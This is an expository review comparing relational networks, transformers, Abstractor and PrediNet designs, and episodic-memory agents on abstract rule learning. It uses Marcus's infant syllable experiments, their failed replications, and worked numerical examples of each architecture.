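# Relational Networks, Transformers and Episodic-Memory Agents Compared on Abstract Rule Learning

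## Abstract rules, surface statistics and how tests tell them apart

An abstract rule is a regularity stated over relations or roles, such as "the first and third items are the same", that holds whatever the items are. Neural networks can often reach the right answer without such a rule by using surface statistics, which are regularities in the particular words, colours or local patterns of the training examples that predict the answer well enough. Researchers have designed several kinds of network hoping they would learn the rule instead. Some compare items pair by pair, and others store past events and look them up later. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, let each part of the input draw on every other part. Researchers still disagree about how much the design matters compared with the training data and the form of the task, largely because it is hard to find a test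 that a learner without the rule would fail.

### An example with syllables

In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues played two minutes of synthetic speech to 7-month-old infants. Some infants heard ABA triplets, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB triplets, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The experimenters then played triplets of new syllables, some ABA ("wo fe wo") and some ABB ("wo fe fe"), and timed how long each infant kept looking towards the sound. Fifteen of the sixteen infants looked longer when the triplets broke the pattern they had heard before. Marcus's team concluded that the infants had learned the rule.

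Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, reprint the syllables, from which one can work out ways to pass the test without learning the rule. Suppose a learner has heard the sixteen ABA training triplets and must now tell "ga ti ga" from "ga ti ti". It could memorise the triplets and check whether the new one is among them. It could also use transitional probabilities, meaning the chance that one item follows another. The training triplets combine four A syllables (ga, li, ni, ta) with four B syllables (ti, na, gi, la), so within a triplet "ti" is followed by "ga" with probability 1/4 and by another "ti" with probability 0. A learner with only a table of these probabilities would answer correctly, as would a learner with the ABA rule, which is x₁ = x₃ and x₁ ≠ x₂.

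Tests with new syllables distinguish these learners. The memoriser has not stored "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe", and the counter assigns probability 0 to every transition in both triplets, so these two learners can only guess.

Infants in the first experiment could still have relied on a pattern of sounds. The consonants of "ga ti ga" run voiced, unvoiced, voiced (the vocal cords vibrate for g and not for t), and so do those of both ABA test triplets. An infant could have learned that sequence and carried it over to the new syllables. Marcus's team chose syllables for a second experiment that removed this cue. In a third, they compared AAB with ABB, so that noticing a doubled syllable would not be enough to tell the patterns apart. Infants again looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern, 15 of 16 in the second experiment and all 16 in the third. Even in the third experiment, a learner could have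 succeeded by noticing only whether the last two syllables matched, which is also a relation but covers less than the full pattern.

The infant result has not replicated well. *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) repeated the ABA–ABB comparison with the original sounds and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, and found no difference in looking time. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months from 30 laboratories, using new syllables that suit many languages, and also found no effect. Its data were about thirty times as probable if infants had no preference as if they had one, and only one of its 31 samples, a group of 15 infants, showed a significant effect.

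An earlier meta-analysis, *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, covered 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and reported robust evidence that infants learn repetition rules, most clearly from meaningful stimuli such as speech. The large null result probably deserves more weight than the meta-analysis, because the journal accepted the study's plan before the data came in, which rules out the selective publication that can inflate a meta-analysis. Infants may still learn such rules under conditions that nobody has yet identified.

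The damage to research on networks is limited, because adults easily recognise ABA in new material and the logic of the test does not depend on babies passing it. But the old argument that a seven-month-old can learn something from two minutes of speech that a network cannot is no longer well supported.

### What makes a rule relational

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, give a more exact definition. Take the input items X = (x₁, …, x_N), throw the items away, and keep only the results of comparing them in pairs:

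$$R = \{r(x_i, x_j)\}_{i \neq j}$$

A task is relational if some set of comparisons R within the input X is enough to predict the answer Y. The mutual information I(R;Y) then equals I(X;Y), meaning that the comparisons carry as much information about the answer as the full input does.

Three items can be compared in three pairs: first with second, first with third, and second with third. If each comparison gives only "same" or "different", ABA gives different, same, different, and ABB gives different, different, same. These lists contain no syllables, so a learner that received only R would have to treat "wo fe wo" exactly as it treats "ga ti ga". A learner that receives X may find the same solution, but many others are available to it, including the table of transitions.

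Which solution a learner favours depends on its inductive biases. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a puzzle in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Someone learns that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to propose another. Two learners give different answers that both fit the evidence. One offers "3,4 -> 5" because it thinks in terms of the number line, and the other offers "3,4 -> 3" because it prefers strings that share characters with the example.

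A neural network's inductive bias comes partly from its architecture, which is the layout of its parts and connections and the operations they carry out, all fixed by the designer before training. It also comes from earlier training, as Griffiths and colleagues stress, and a network already trained on a great deal of material may generalise quite differently from one that starts from scratch. An observed bias towards rules is therefore not enough by itself to show that the architecture caused it.

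### How a network learns, and why new items are hard

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit adds up the weighted activity of the units that feed it and passes on a result. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, using thousands of examples or many more. The network's first stage usually turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item in all later stages. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries its internal activity from each step to the next, so its response to the third syllable can depend on the first.

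Marcus's team tested a simple recurrent network on the infant task. At every step, this kind of network copies the activity of its middle layer into extra units, which feed back in with the next syllable. They trained it to predict the next syllable, and it did well on the training stream but poorly on the new triplets. If each syllable has its own input unit, this happens because the unit for "wo" is never active during training, so its outgoing weights never change and nothing the network learned about "ga" transfers to "wo".

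Learning can carry over to new syllables if the input units stand for features such as voicing, because the new syllables then activate some of the units that training has already adjusted. How far it carries over depends on what the old and new items share, either in the input or in the embeddings the network builds from it.

### The dispute over variables

Marcus (2003) describes an algebraic rule as a relation between variables, which are placeholders that any item can fill. For example, "stem + ing" gives the progressive of any English verb. Marcus concluded from the network's failure that a network without variables could mimic such a rule only for the items in its training. The criticism was aimed at the popular kinds of neural network, and Marcus allowed that some other designs might implement rules.

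Researchers replied within months, mostly with working networks. Alhama and Zuidema review a dozen models of the infant experiment, eleven of them neural networks. Much of the argument over these models concerns where information about sameness enters the model.

Seidenberg and Elman trained a network to sort syllable sequences by whether they fitted a pattern, and it generalised to new syllables. Marcus objected that the feedback already contained the rule, because something outside the network had to check whether two syllables matched before giving it the right answer. In *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, Seidenberg and Elman (1999) replied that feedback defines the task but does not determine how the network performs it.

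Negishi replaced the on–off input units of a simple recurrent network with units that took real numbers representing vowel height and place of articulation. The network then made larger errors on the wrong pattern, much as the infants had looked longer at it. Marcus replied that a unit that can take any value works as a variable, because a link of weight 1 can copy its value. Alhama and Zuidema are not convinced, because the network's middle layer transforms the values and so prevents direct copying.

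Shultz and Bale (2001), in *Neural Network Simulation of Infant Familiarization to Artificial Sentences*, also reproduced the infant data without explicit rules or variables. Altmann and Dienes suggested that infants may not differ much from statistical learners. The modellers judged success by different criteria, so their networks are hard to compare.

Alhama and Zuidema considered the question unsettled in 2019. Visser and colleagues still do, and say their null result cannot settle it. Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbolic rules describe the problem a mind has to solve, while neural networks describe the process that approximately solves it. That may well be right, but it leaves open which networks come close to the rule, and after what training.

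### The tasks

Most comparisons between architectures use a few small tasks. *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) presents the most relevant versions of the first four tasks below, using pictures of single characters as the objects.

| Task | What the learner gets | Correct response | Score by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same–different | Two objects | Whether they are the same | 50% |
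| Relational match-to-sample (RMTS) | A sample pair and two further pairs | The pair with the same relation as the sample | 50% |
| Identity rules | A full row (ABA, ABB or AAA), a second row lacking its last object, four options | The option that gives the second row the same pattern | 25% |
| Distribution-of-three | A row of three objects, a second row with two of them in any order, four options | The missing object | 25% |
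| Raven-type matrix | A 3 × 3 grid of figures with the last cell empty, commonly eight options | The figure that completes the grid's rule or rules | 12.5% with eight options |
| Tile-revealing game | A board of covered tiles that hides a pattern | Uncovering the pattern with few misses | Depends on the board |

Relational match-to-sample (RMTS) is harder than it looks because the learner has to compare relations, not objects. If the sample is two circles and the options are two squares or a star beside a moon, the correct answer is the two squares, because they match each other as the circles do. Neither option contains a circle, so the learner can't find the answer by matching shapes to the sample.

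Researchers once thought that other animals could do this task, but later found that the large arrays of objects in those experiments allowed a simpler solution. An array of identical objects looks far more orderly than an array of different ones, so an animal can match arrays by orderliness without comparing relations. Webb and colleagues use pairs of objects to remove that cue.

Puzzles in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test, can combine several rules. The distribution-of-three task isolates one of them, which makes a wrong answer easier to interpret.

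In the tile game, unlike in the other tasks, the learner acts. It uncovers one tile at a time, sees whether that tile belongs to the pattern, and decides where to look next. The patterns across many boards share a rule, such as mirror symmetry, and a learner that grasps the rule can infer tiles that are still covered.

### Separating the rule from the statistics

The simplest method is to withhold some objects from training and use only those in the test. Webb and colleagues start with 100 characters and withhold 0, 50, 85 or 95 of them, or as many as 98 for same–different, where two characters are enough to train on. With 0 withheld, the test only rearranges familiar characters. Withholding objects makes it one kind of out-of-distribution test, in which the test examples differ systematically from the training examples. A network that passes does not rely on memory of particular objects,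 though it may still rely on features that old and new objects share, as with voicing in the syllables. If it fails, what it learned does not carry over to new objects. The cause may be the comparison itself or, at an earlier stage, poor embeddings of unfamiliar pictures.

Every board in the tile game uses the same few kinds of tile, so withholding objects is not a suitable test. Researchers can instead build a second set of boards, called task metamers, that have similar local regularities but no underlying rule, and compare performance on the two sets. A learner that does better on the rule-made boards has probably used something beyond the matched statistics. If it does equally well or better on the metamers, its score on the rule-made boards is no evidence that it learned the rule.

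A third method makes the rule and surface familiarity favor different answers. After training on ABA, the learner might have to choose between "wo fe wo", which follows the pattern with new syllables, and "ga ti ti", which breaks it with familiar ones. If it chooses "wo fe wo", it is giving the relation more weight than the familiar syllables. The opposite choice doesn't show that it failed to learn the rule, because it may have learned the rule but relied more on familiarity.

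The first three methods use only a network's answers, while the fourth intervenes inside the network, an approach whose rationale dates back to the 1999 exchange. In a letter printed beside that of Seidenberg and Elman, Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin reported that the internal activity of their recurrent network contained enough information to separate triplets that fitted the trained pattern from triplets that broke it. Marcus pointed out that the test had only four distinct triplets and the network had 80 internal units, so a boundary separating the two kinds of triplet was almost certain to exist. He argued that better evidence would show that the internal representations play a causal role in behaviour.

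Researchers can now run that experiment directly by recording a network's internal code while it applies one rule, then inserting that code while it works on a problem under another rule. The flip rate is the share of trials on which the answer switches to match the inserted rule. A high flip rate means that the code helps to produce the answer. A low one means that the network may carry the information without using it, or that the relevant part of the code may be elsewhere in the network.

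## Relation networks, transformers and similarity-matrix networks

Most of the networks that researchers compare on abstract rules start with an encoder, which turns each item into an embedding, and end with a decision stage, which produces the answer. The decision stage is often a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a few layers of units in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The networks differ in the layers between the encoder and the decision stage, and these layers determine whether the decision stage can receive the items' embeddings or only the results of comparing them.

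For example, suppose the embedding of "ga" is (1, 1, 0), the embedding of "ti" is (0, 1, 1), and each design receives the sequence "ga ti ga". Real embeddings are longer, often 128 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

### CoRelNet

CoRelNet (Compositional Relational Network) is the simplest of these designs. Kerg, Mittal and colleagues introduced it in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) to find the smallest set of assumptions that would let a network apply a learned relation to new objects.

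It compares items by their dot product, which multiplies two embeddings number by number and adds the results. For "ga" and "ti" this is 1×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 1. For "ga" with itself it is 2, and for "ti" with itself it is also 2. Comparing all three positions with all three positions gives a table:

$$ZZ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

CoRelNet then applies a softmax to each row. A softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so that the row adds up to 1. In the first row the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 7.39, their total is 17.50, and the results are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The full matrix is

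$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & 0.16 & 0.42 \\ 0.21 & 0.58 & 0.21 \\ 0.42 & 0.16 & 0.42 \end{pmatrix}$$

Finally, CoRelNet lays the nine numbers out in a row and feeds them to an MLP with one hidden layer, which produces the answer o:

$$o = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{flatten}(R))$$

The MLP never receives (1, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1), but it can still distinguish the patterns, because for "ga ti ti" the last number in the first row would be 0.21 instead of 0.42. Each of the nine numbers has its own weights in the MLP, so the network can treat a match between positions 1 and 3 differently from a match between positions 2 and 3. However, the number of items is fixed, so an MLP built for nine similarities cannot accept sixteen.

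The matrix is not completely free of the items, however. Suppose the new syllables "wo" and "fe" have the embeddings (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The dot products for "wo fe wo" are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The high and low entries of the first row are in the same places as before, but their values have changed. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of an embedding (4 for "wo" and 1 for "fe"), which is a property of a single item, not a relation between items.

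A step before the comparison reduces this problem. Temporal context normalisation takes each feature in turn, subtracts its mean over the items in the sequence, and divides by its standard deviation. The first feature of "ga ti ga" runs 1, 0, 1 and becomes 0.71, −1.41, 0.71. In "wo fe wo" it runs 2, 0, 2 and becomes exactly the same. If features that do not vary become 0, and the step's learned scale and offset are left aside, both triplets now give one and the same table of dot products:

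$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This works because every feature on which A and B differ in an ABA triplet contributes the same amounts, so the table depends only on how many features differ. Longer sequences with more distinct items do not simplify as much.

Kerg and colleagues also justify using the dot product on the grounds that it always scores identical objects higher than different ones. That is true when all the embeddings have the same magnitude, but not in general. For example, the dot product of (1, 0, 0) with itself is 1, but its dot product with (3, 0, 0) is 3.

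### Transformers

The transformer computes almost the same matrix and uses it for something else. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced it for machine translation. Its central operation, self-attention, multiplies each embedding by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of each item's query with every item's key, turns these scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values:

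$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here d_k is the number of entries in a key. Dot products tend to be larger when vectors have more entries, which would push the softmax into a region where training can barely adjust the weights. Dividing by √d_k counteracts this.

To see what comes out for "ga ti ga", let the three learned matrices leave the embeddings unchanged and skip the division. The weights are then exactly the matrix R above. The output at the first position is

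$$0.42\,(1,1,0) + 0.16\,(0,1,1) + 0.42\,(1,1,0) = (0.84,\ 1.00,\ 0.16)$$

and the output at the middle position is (0.42, 1.00, 0.58). CoRelNet would pass on the weights, while self-attention passes on blends of "ga" and "ti" made with those weights. The similarities have shaped the blend, but a later stage that learns to treat (0.84, 1.00, 0.16) as a sign of ABA has partly learned about "ga" and "ti".

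Features can also bypass attention in a full transformer, which repeats attention over several layers (six in the original encoder). Each layer has several attention heads with their own query, key and value matrices, followed by a small feedforward network that processes each position separately. A residual connection around each of these steps adds the step's input to its output, so the embedding of "ga" would be passed on even if an attention head had extracted only a relation.

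Attention by itself ignores order, so "ga ti ga" and "ga ga ti" produce the same three vectors in a different order. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position code, a list of sines and cosines of different wavelengths, to each embedding. Learned position codes worked about equally well. Both methods combine the position and the item's features in one vector.

A transformer can still represent a rule. In *Abstractors and Relational Cross-Attention*, Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023) grant that it is versatile enough to learn relational tasks from enough data, but they argue that it needs more examples than it should because its representations mix relations with features.

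### Vision-style transformers

A sequence of syllables comes already divided into items, but an image does not. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut images into square patches and treated the patches as words. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16, becomes a sequence of 1,024 patches with 768 numbers each. A learned matrix E turns each patch into an embedding, and the network adds a learned position code:

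$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x_p^1E;\ x_p^2E;\ \dots;\ x_p^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The first entry, x_class, is a learned vector that does not correspond to any patch. Its state after the last layer summarizes the image, and a final stage uses this summary to choose a label.

The position codes contain no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. Convolutional networks, the older standard for images, have this built in because they apply the same small filters across the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their transformer was a few percentage points behind convolutional networks of similar size after training on 1.3 million images, but matched or beat them after training on 14 to 300 million. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". This conclusion may not extend to abstract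 rules, because they studied object recognition in photographs, which often depends on surface features.

A patch does not always contain exactly one object, which makes relations between objects harder to extract. The tile-revealing game in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) avoids this difficulty because the vision-style transformer received each of the 49 tiles on the 7 × 7 board as one token. Three numbers, one of them 1 and the others 0, showed whether the tile was covered, red or blue, and a learned position code gave its place on the board.

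### The Abstractor

Altabaa and colleagues changed one term of self-attention. Their relational cross-attention keeps the queries and keys but replaces the values with symbols, which are vectors that identify an item without describing it:

$$A = \sigma_{\text{rel}}\!\left(\phi_q(X)\,\phi_k(X)^\top\right)S$$

The functions φ_q and φ_k produce the queries and keys from the items X, and S holds the symbols. Ordinary self-attention uses φ_v(X), values computed from the items, in place of S. An Abstractor is a module of one or more layers, each of which applies this operation and then a feedforward network.

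In the simplest scheme, each symbol belongs to a position, so the first item gets s₁ whether it is "ga" or "wo". If the three symbols are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the queries and keys are the same as before, the output at the first position is 0.42 s₁ + 0.16 s₂ + 0.42 s₃ = (0.42, 0.16, 0.42), which is the first row of CoRelNet's matrix. The Abstractor passes on the same information as CoRelNet, in a form that further transformer layers can process.

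The function σ_rel can be a softmax or something else. A softmax keeps only the differences between the scores in a row, so it gives 2, 1, 2 and 12, 11, 12 identical weights. Altabaa and colleagues found that this normalisation is useful in some tasks but can hide relevant information in others.

The Abstractor computes queries and keys with different matrices, so the score for a pair can change when the two items swap places. This lets it represent relations such as "is greater than", which a standard CoRelNet cannot represent because its dot product is the same in both directions. The Abstractor can also use several heads to compare colour, shape and number separately, while CoRelNet has one score for each pair.

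This freedom is a disadvantage on tasks about sameness. When Kerg and colleagues replaced the symmetric dot product in their networks with a learned asymmetric one, the networks were worse at applying their rules to new objects. The asymmetric version could have become symmetric during training but did not, so training doesn't always find a solution that a network can represent.

Some Abstractors reintroduce item features. In symbolic attention, the network selects each symbol from a learned library according to the item's features, which Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge weakens the separation between features and relations. For mathematics problems, they also connected an ordinary transformer encoder directly to the decoder, alongside the Abstractor, because the answer depends on the actual numbers and letters as well as their relations.

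Language models need the same compromise. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, used Altabaa and Lafferty's Dual Attention Transformer, which puts ordinary and relational heads side by side in each layer, for example nine and three. In its full form, a relational head at position i computes

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\left(r(x_i,x_j)W_r + s_{ij}W_s\right)$$

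The weight α_ij selects which items to draw on, and r(x_i, x_j) is a separate list of learned comparisons. In the original Abstractor, by contrast, a single number per head both selects the item and describes the relation. The learned matrices W_r and W_s map the comparisons and the symbol s_ij into a common format. The ordinary heads still carry the words' own features, so later stages can use those features as well as the relations.

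### The Relation Network

The Relation Network (RN) is older than these designs and uses no dot products. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, defined it as

$$\mathrm{RN}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = f\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g(x_i, x_j)\Big)$$

where x₁ to xₙ are the items, and g and f are MLPs. The function g processes every pair with the same weights, the network adds up the results, and f turns the sum into an answer. Sharing g saves a great deal of learning. An ordinary MLP that took in all n items at once would have to learn the same comparison separately for each of the n² pairs.

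The three syllables of "ga ti ga" make nine ordered pairs, counting each syllable with itself. For the pair "ga", "ti", the function g receives all six numbers, (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The sum that reaches f is

$$4g(\text{ga},\text{ga}) + 2g(\text{ga},\text{ti}) + 2g(\text{ti},\text{ga}) + g(\text{ti},\text{ti})$$

The content of this sum depends entirely on g. If training has produced a g that returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the sum is 5, and it would be 5 for any other syllables in the same pattern. If g copies its first item, the sum is (6, 9, 3), which describes the syllables without comparing them. The architecture allows both, so the network may learn to recognise particular syllables if that is enough to succeed in training.

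Summing also discards order. "Ti ga ti" follows ABA and "ga ti ti" follows ABB, but they contain the same three syllables and so give the same sum. No choice of f and g could separate them. Santoro and colleagues solved this by tagging each item with its position. For images, the items were cells in a convolutional network's feature grid, each tagged with its coordinates. A cell might cover an object, part of one, or only background.

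In 2017, the RN correctly answered 95.5% of the questions in CLEVR, which are about computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. People scored 92.6%, and the best network reported when CLEVR came out scored 68.5%. The test scenes used the same kinds of object as the training scenes, so the result is weak evidence that the RN can apply rules to unfamiliar objects.

### PrediNet

PrediNet selects a few pairs instead of summing over all of them. Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2019), in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, wanted a network whose output would correspond to logical statements about objects. Its input is a table L with one row of features for each region of the image, including the region's two coordinates. Each head h computes two queries, Q₁ and Q₂, from the whole image and compares them with keys K that all heads share. The resulting weights pick out two objects:

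$$E_1^h = \mathrm{softmax}(Q_1^hK^\top)L, \qquad E_2^h = \mathrm{softmax}(Q_2^hK^\top)L$$

A learned matrix W_S, also common to all heads, then maps both objects onto a set of scales, and the head subtracts one from the other:

$$D^h = E_1^hW_S - E_2^hW_S$$

The head outputs D and the coordinates of the two objects. Each number in D measures how far apart they are on one learned scale. Shanahan and colleagues used 32 heads and 16 scales. Each head produced 16 numbers in D and four coordinates, so the decision stage received 32 × 20 = 640 numbers.

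For "ga ti ga", a head that selects the first and third syllables gives a difference of zero on every scale. It would do so for any other ABA triplet, so "same" has one code for all items. A head that selects the first and second syllables gives (1, 0, −1) if W_S leaves the embeddings unchanged, but the code for "different" varies with the syllables.

The difference between two selections' features can even reveal one of the selected objects almost completely. If the second selection falls on empty background, whose features are always the same, subtracting them only shifts the first object's features by a constant. PrediNet therefore limits the feature information it passes on but does not block it entirely.

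### The relational bottleneck

The table shows what each design passes on for two ABA triplets after both are normalised as described above. Kerg and colleagues applied this normalisation to every network they compared, so it alone cannot explain why some transferred a rule better than others. The other settings match the worked examples, with no position codes or residual connections.

| Design | "ga ti ga" | "wo fe wo" |
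|---|---|---|
| CoRelNet, first row of the matrix | (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) |
| Abstractor, first position | (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) |
| Self-attention, first position | (0.66, 0, −0.66) | (0.66, −0.66, 0) |
| PrediNet, first item minus second | (2.12, 0, −2.12) | (2.12, −2.12, 0) |
| RN, if g detects matches | 5 | 5 |
| RN, if g squares the features of its first item | (9, 0, 9) | (9, 9, 0) |

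In CoRelNet and the Abstractor, the decision stage cannot distinguish the two triplets, so whatever it learned about the first applies to the second. A transformer or an RN would have to learn to ignore the difference.

Webb and colleagues call this restriction the relational bottleneck, which they define as any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to later reasoning. Their review presents three networks that implement it: CoRelNet, the Abstractor and the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), a recurrent network with an external memory. They argue that the RN and standard attention lack this bottleneck, and that the RN is therefore prone to learning shortcuts that fit the training data.

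They derive the idea from information bottleneck theory. A network turns its input X into a compressed version Z and predicts the answer Y from Z. Z is sufficient if it keeps all the information that X has about Y, and minimal if no other sufficient version keeps less information about X. The best compromise between compression and prediction is the Z that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(Z) = I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

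where I is mutual information and β sets how much prediction counts relative to compression.

Marcus's training syllables make 16 ABA triplets and 16 ABB triplets. If all 32 are equally likely, identifying a triplet takes 5 bits and identifying its pattern takes 1 bit. A network that passes on the whole triplet scores 5 − β. One that passes on only the same-or-different comparisons scores 1 − β, which is four bits lower, and so better, whatever β is. Passing on nothing scores 0, so the comparisons are the best of the three whenever β is greater than 1.

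None of these networks calculates this quantity during training. Finding a minimal and sufficient Z from data is very hard when the inputs are as complex as images, so Webb and colleagues propose building the restriction into the architecture instead. This shrinks the set of solutions training has to search. The restriction helps only if the task is relational, because otherwise it discards something the answer depends on.

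The CoRelNet that Kumar and colleagues trained on the tile game illustrates the risk of relying on a similarity matrix. It computed a 49 × 49 matrix of dot products between tiles, in which an entry is 1 if two tiles are in the same state and 0 otherwise. The matrix groups matching tiles but does not directly indicate which group is red. Swapping red and blue across the whole board would leave it unchanged, although red tiles earn a reward and blue ones a penalty.

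The restriction is also looser than the definition suggests. Webb and colleagues state that dot products ensure genuinely relational representations, but they also cite a proof that dot products with separate query and key encoders can approximate any function of two items, including functions that ignore one of them. If the key encoder gives every item the same vector, the "relation" depends only on the query item. A symmetric dot product cannot do this, though its diagonal can still reveal the length of an embedding. The bottleneck therefore seems to strongly favour relations rather than guarantee them, especially in the more flexible designs.

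### Similar names for different networks

"Relational network" can mean several of these designs, and the differences affect what a result shows. The 2023 task-metamer study by Kumar and colleagues tested CoRelNet (under its full name, Compositional Relational Network), not Santoro's RN, so its CoRelNet results apply to a design that passes on only similarities. The RN that Shanahan and colleagues compared with PrediNet also differed from Santoro's, because it averaged the outputs for all pairs instead of summing them.

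"Relational bottleneck" also has a second meaning. In Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), *Relational Bottleneck Models*, a vision-language model first describes an image in triplets, such as "a cat", "stands on", "moss-covered branch". It then answers the question from the triplets, without access to the image. This is meant to make the model's stated reasons the actual basis of its answer. Because the triplets name the objects, they pass on information about the items, which the bottleneck of Webb and colleagues is meant to prevent.

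## Recurrent agents with episodic memory

An agent is a network that chooses actions. It gets its evidence one piece at a time, partly through its own choices, so it has to retain what it has found. Some agents retain this information only in the activity of a recurrent network, while others also have an episodic memory, which stores a separate entry for each past event.

### The LSTM meta-learner

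The standard recurrent agent uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its activity it keeps, replaces and passes on at each step. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues gave an LSTM the agent's last action and the reward that followed, along with the current observation in tasks that had one. They trained it by meta-reinforcement learning, rewarding it on many related tasks so that it would learn new tasks of the same family quickly. Yan Duan and colleagues presented the same idea in *RL²* (2016) the same month.

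Each episode presents a new task and starts with the LSTM's activity reset. During testing the weights are frozen, so anything the agent learns about the new task has to be in its activity. In the tile game, Kumar and colleagues' LSTM receives the board, the position of the last tile it uncovered and the reward, which is +1 for most red tiles and −1 for blue ones. Finding red leaves the LSTM in a different state from finding blue, which can change its next choice.

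Wang's team first trained the LSTM on pairs of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. After 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, it lost less reward on new pairs than two standard algorithms, though more than the optimal strategy. Without the reward input, it performed at chance.

Agents with the same architecture developed different biases because they were trained on different tasks. In some tasks, the two machines' reward probabilities always added up to 1, so a failure on one machine was evidence in favour of the other. Agents trained on these pairs learned to use this relationship and came close to the optimal strategy, but they did worse on machines with unrelated probabilities. Agents trained on unrelated machines showed the opposite pattern.

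Another experiment, modelled on Harry Harlow's 1949 work with monkeys, tested whether agents could apply a rule to new objects. Wang and colleagues trained their agents on 1,000 photographs and tested them on 1,000 others. In each episode, the agent chose between the same two photographs for up to ten trials. One photograph earned +1 and the other −1 throughout the episode, whichever side they appeared on. The first choice is a guess, but an agent that knows the rule should be right from the second trial on.

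The successful agents chose correctly from the second trial on. With the best settings, 43% of training runs reached the top score with two stacked LSTMs, and 26% with one. An ordinary LSTM can therefore apply a simple rule to new objects, at least after training on a thousand others, but whether it learns to do so depends partly on chance.

### The Episodic Planning Network

An LSTM has to store everything it has found in a fixed number of units, but an episodic memory avoids this limit. Earlier agents with episodic memory, including MERLIN and the Memory Recall Agent (MRA), looked up relevant entries, added them together and passed the sum to an MLP. In *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020) suspected that this was too crude for planning.

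Suppose an agent has gone right from the bakery to the school, and on another occasion down from the school to the park. To go from the bakery to the park for the first time, it has to chain the two events. Adding the memory entries together makes it harder to tell which move belongs to which place.

The Episodic Planning Network (EPN) adds one entry to its store at each time step. The entry joins the embeddings of the previous observation, the action and the observation that followed, for example (bakery, right, school). To choose an action, the network does the following:

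1. It attaches the embedding of the current goal to every entry.
2. It runs self-attention over all the entries several times, using the same weights each time.
3. It attaches the embedding of the current observation to each resulting row and passes every row through the same MLP.
4. It takes the largest value of each feature across the rows, which leaves a single vector.
5. It passes this vector, together with the embeddings of the current observation and the goal, to the policy network, a small MLP that outputs a probability for each action.

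If B₀ is the table of entries with the goal attached, each round of step 2 computes

$$B_{i+1} = f\big(B_i + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(B_i))\big)$$

Here LayerNorm rescales each row, and f is a small network that processes each row separately.

If the park is the goal, one round could mark (school, down, park) as one move away from it. The next round could use that mark to label (bakery, right, school) as two moves away. Step 3 would then only have to find the best entry that starts from the agent's current position. The architecture encourages this approach but does not force it. The attention rounds do not receive the current position, so their result has to be useful from anywhere on the map.

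### The EPN's original tests

Ritter and colleagues built two tests. In one, the Memory&Planning Game, the agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid of symbols and sees only its current symbol and the goal symbol. It has 100 steps to reach as many goals as it can, and the grid changes with every episode. Earlier agents searched efficiently for each goal but did not use what they had found to reach the next one. The EPN took the shortest path after a few goals.

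One-Shot StreetLearn uses photographs from Google Street View. The agent receives one photograph of its current view and one of its goal, and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Each neighbourhood had five intersections and about 380 possible start-goal pairs. Each episode lasted 200 steps.

The EPN reached 28.7 goals per episode, while MERLIN and MRA reached at most 14.5 and an LSTM without a store reached 10.0. These figures come from each design's best run in a large search over settings. MERLIN and MRA have everything the EPN has except the planner (steps 2 to 4), so the store alone added at most 4.5 goals and the planner about 14 more. In the last third of each episode, when the agent had less left to explore, the EPN performed 88% as well as a program that knew the map and always took the shortest route.

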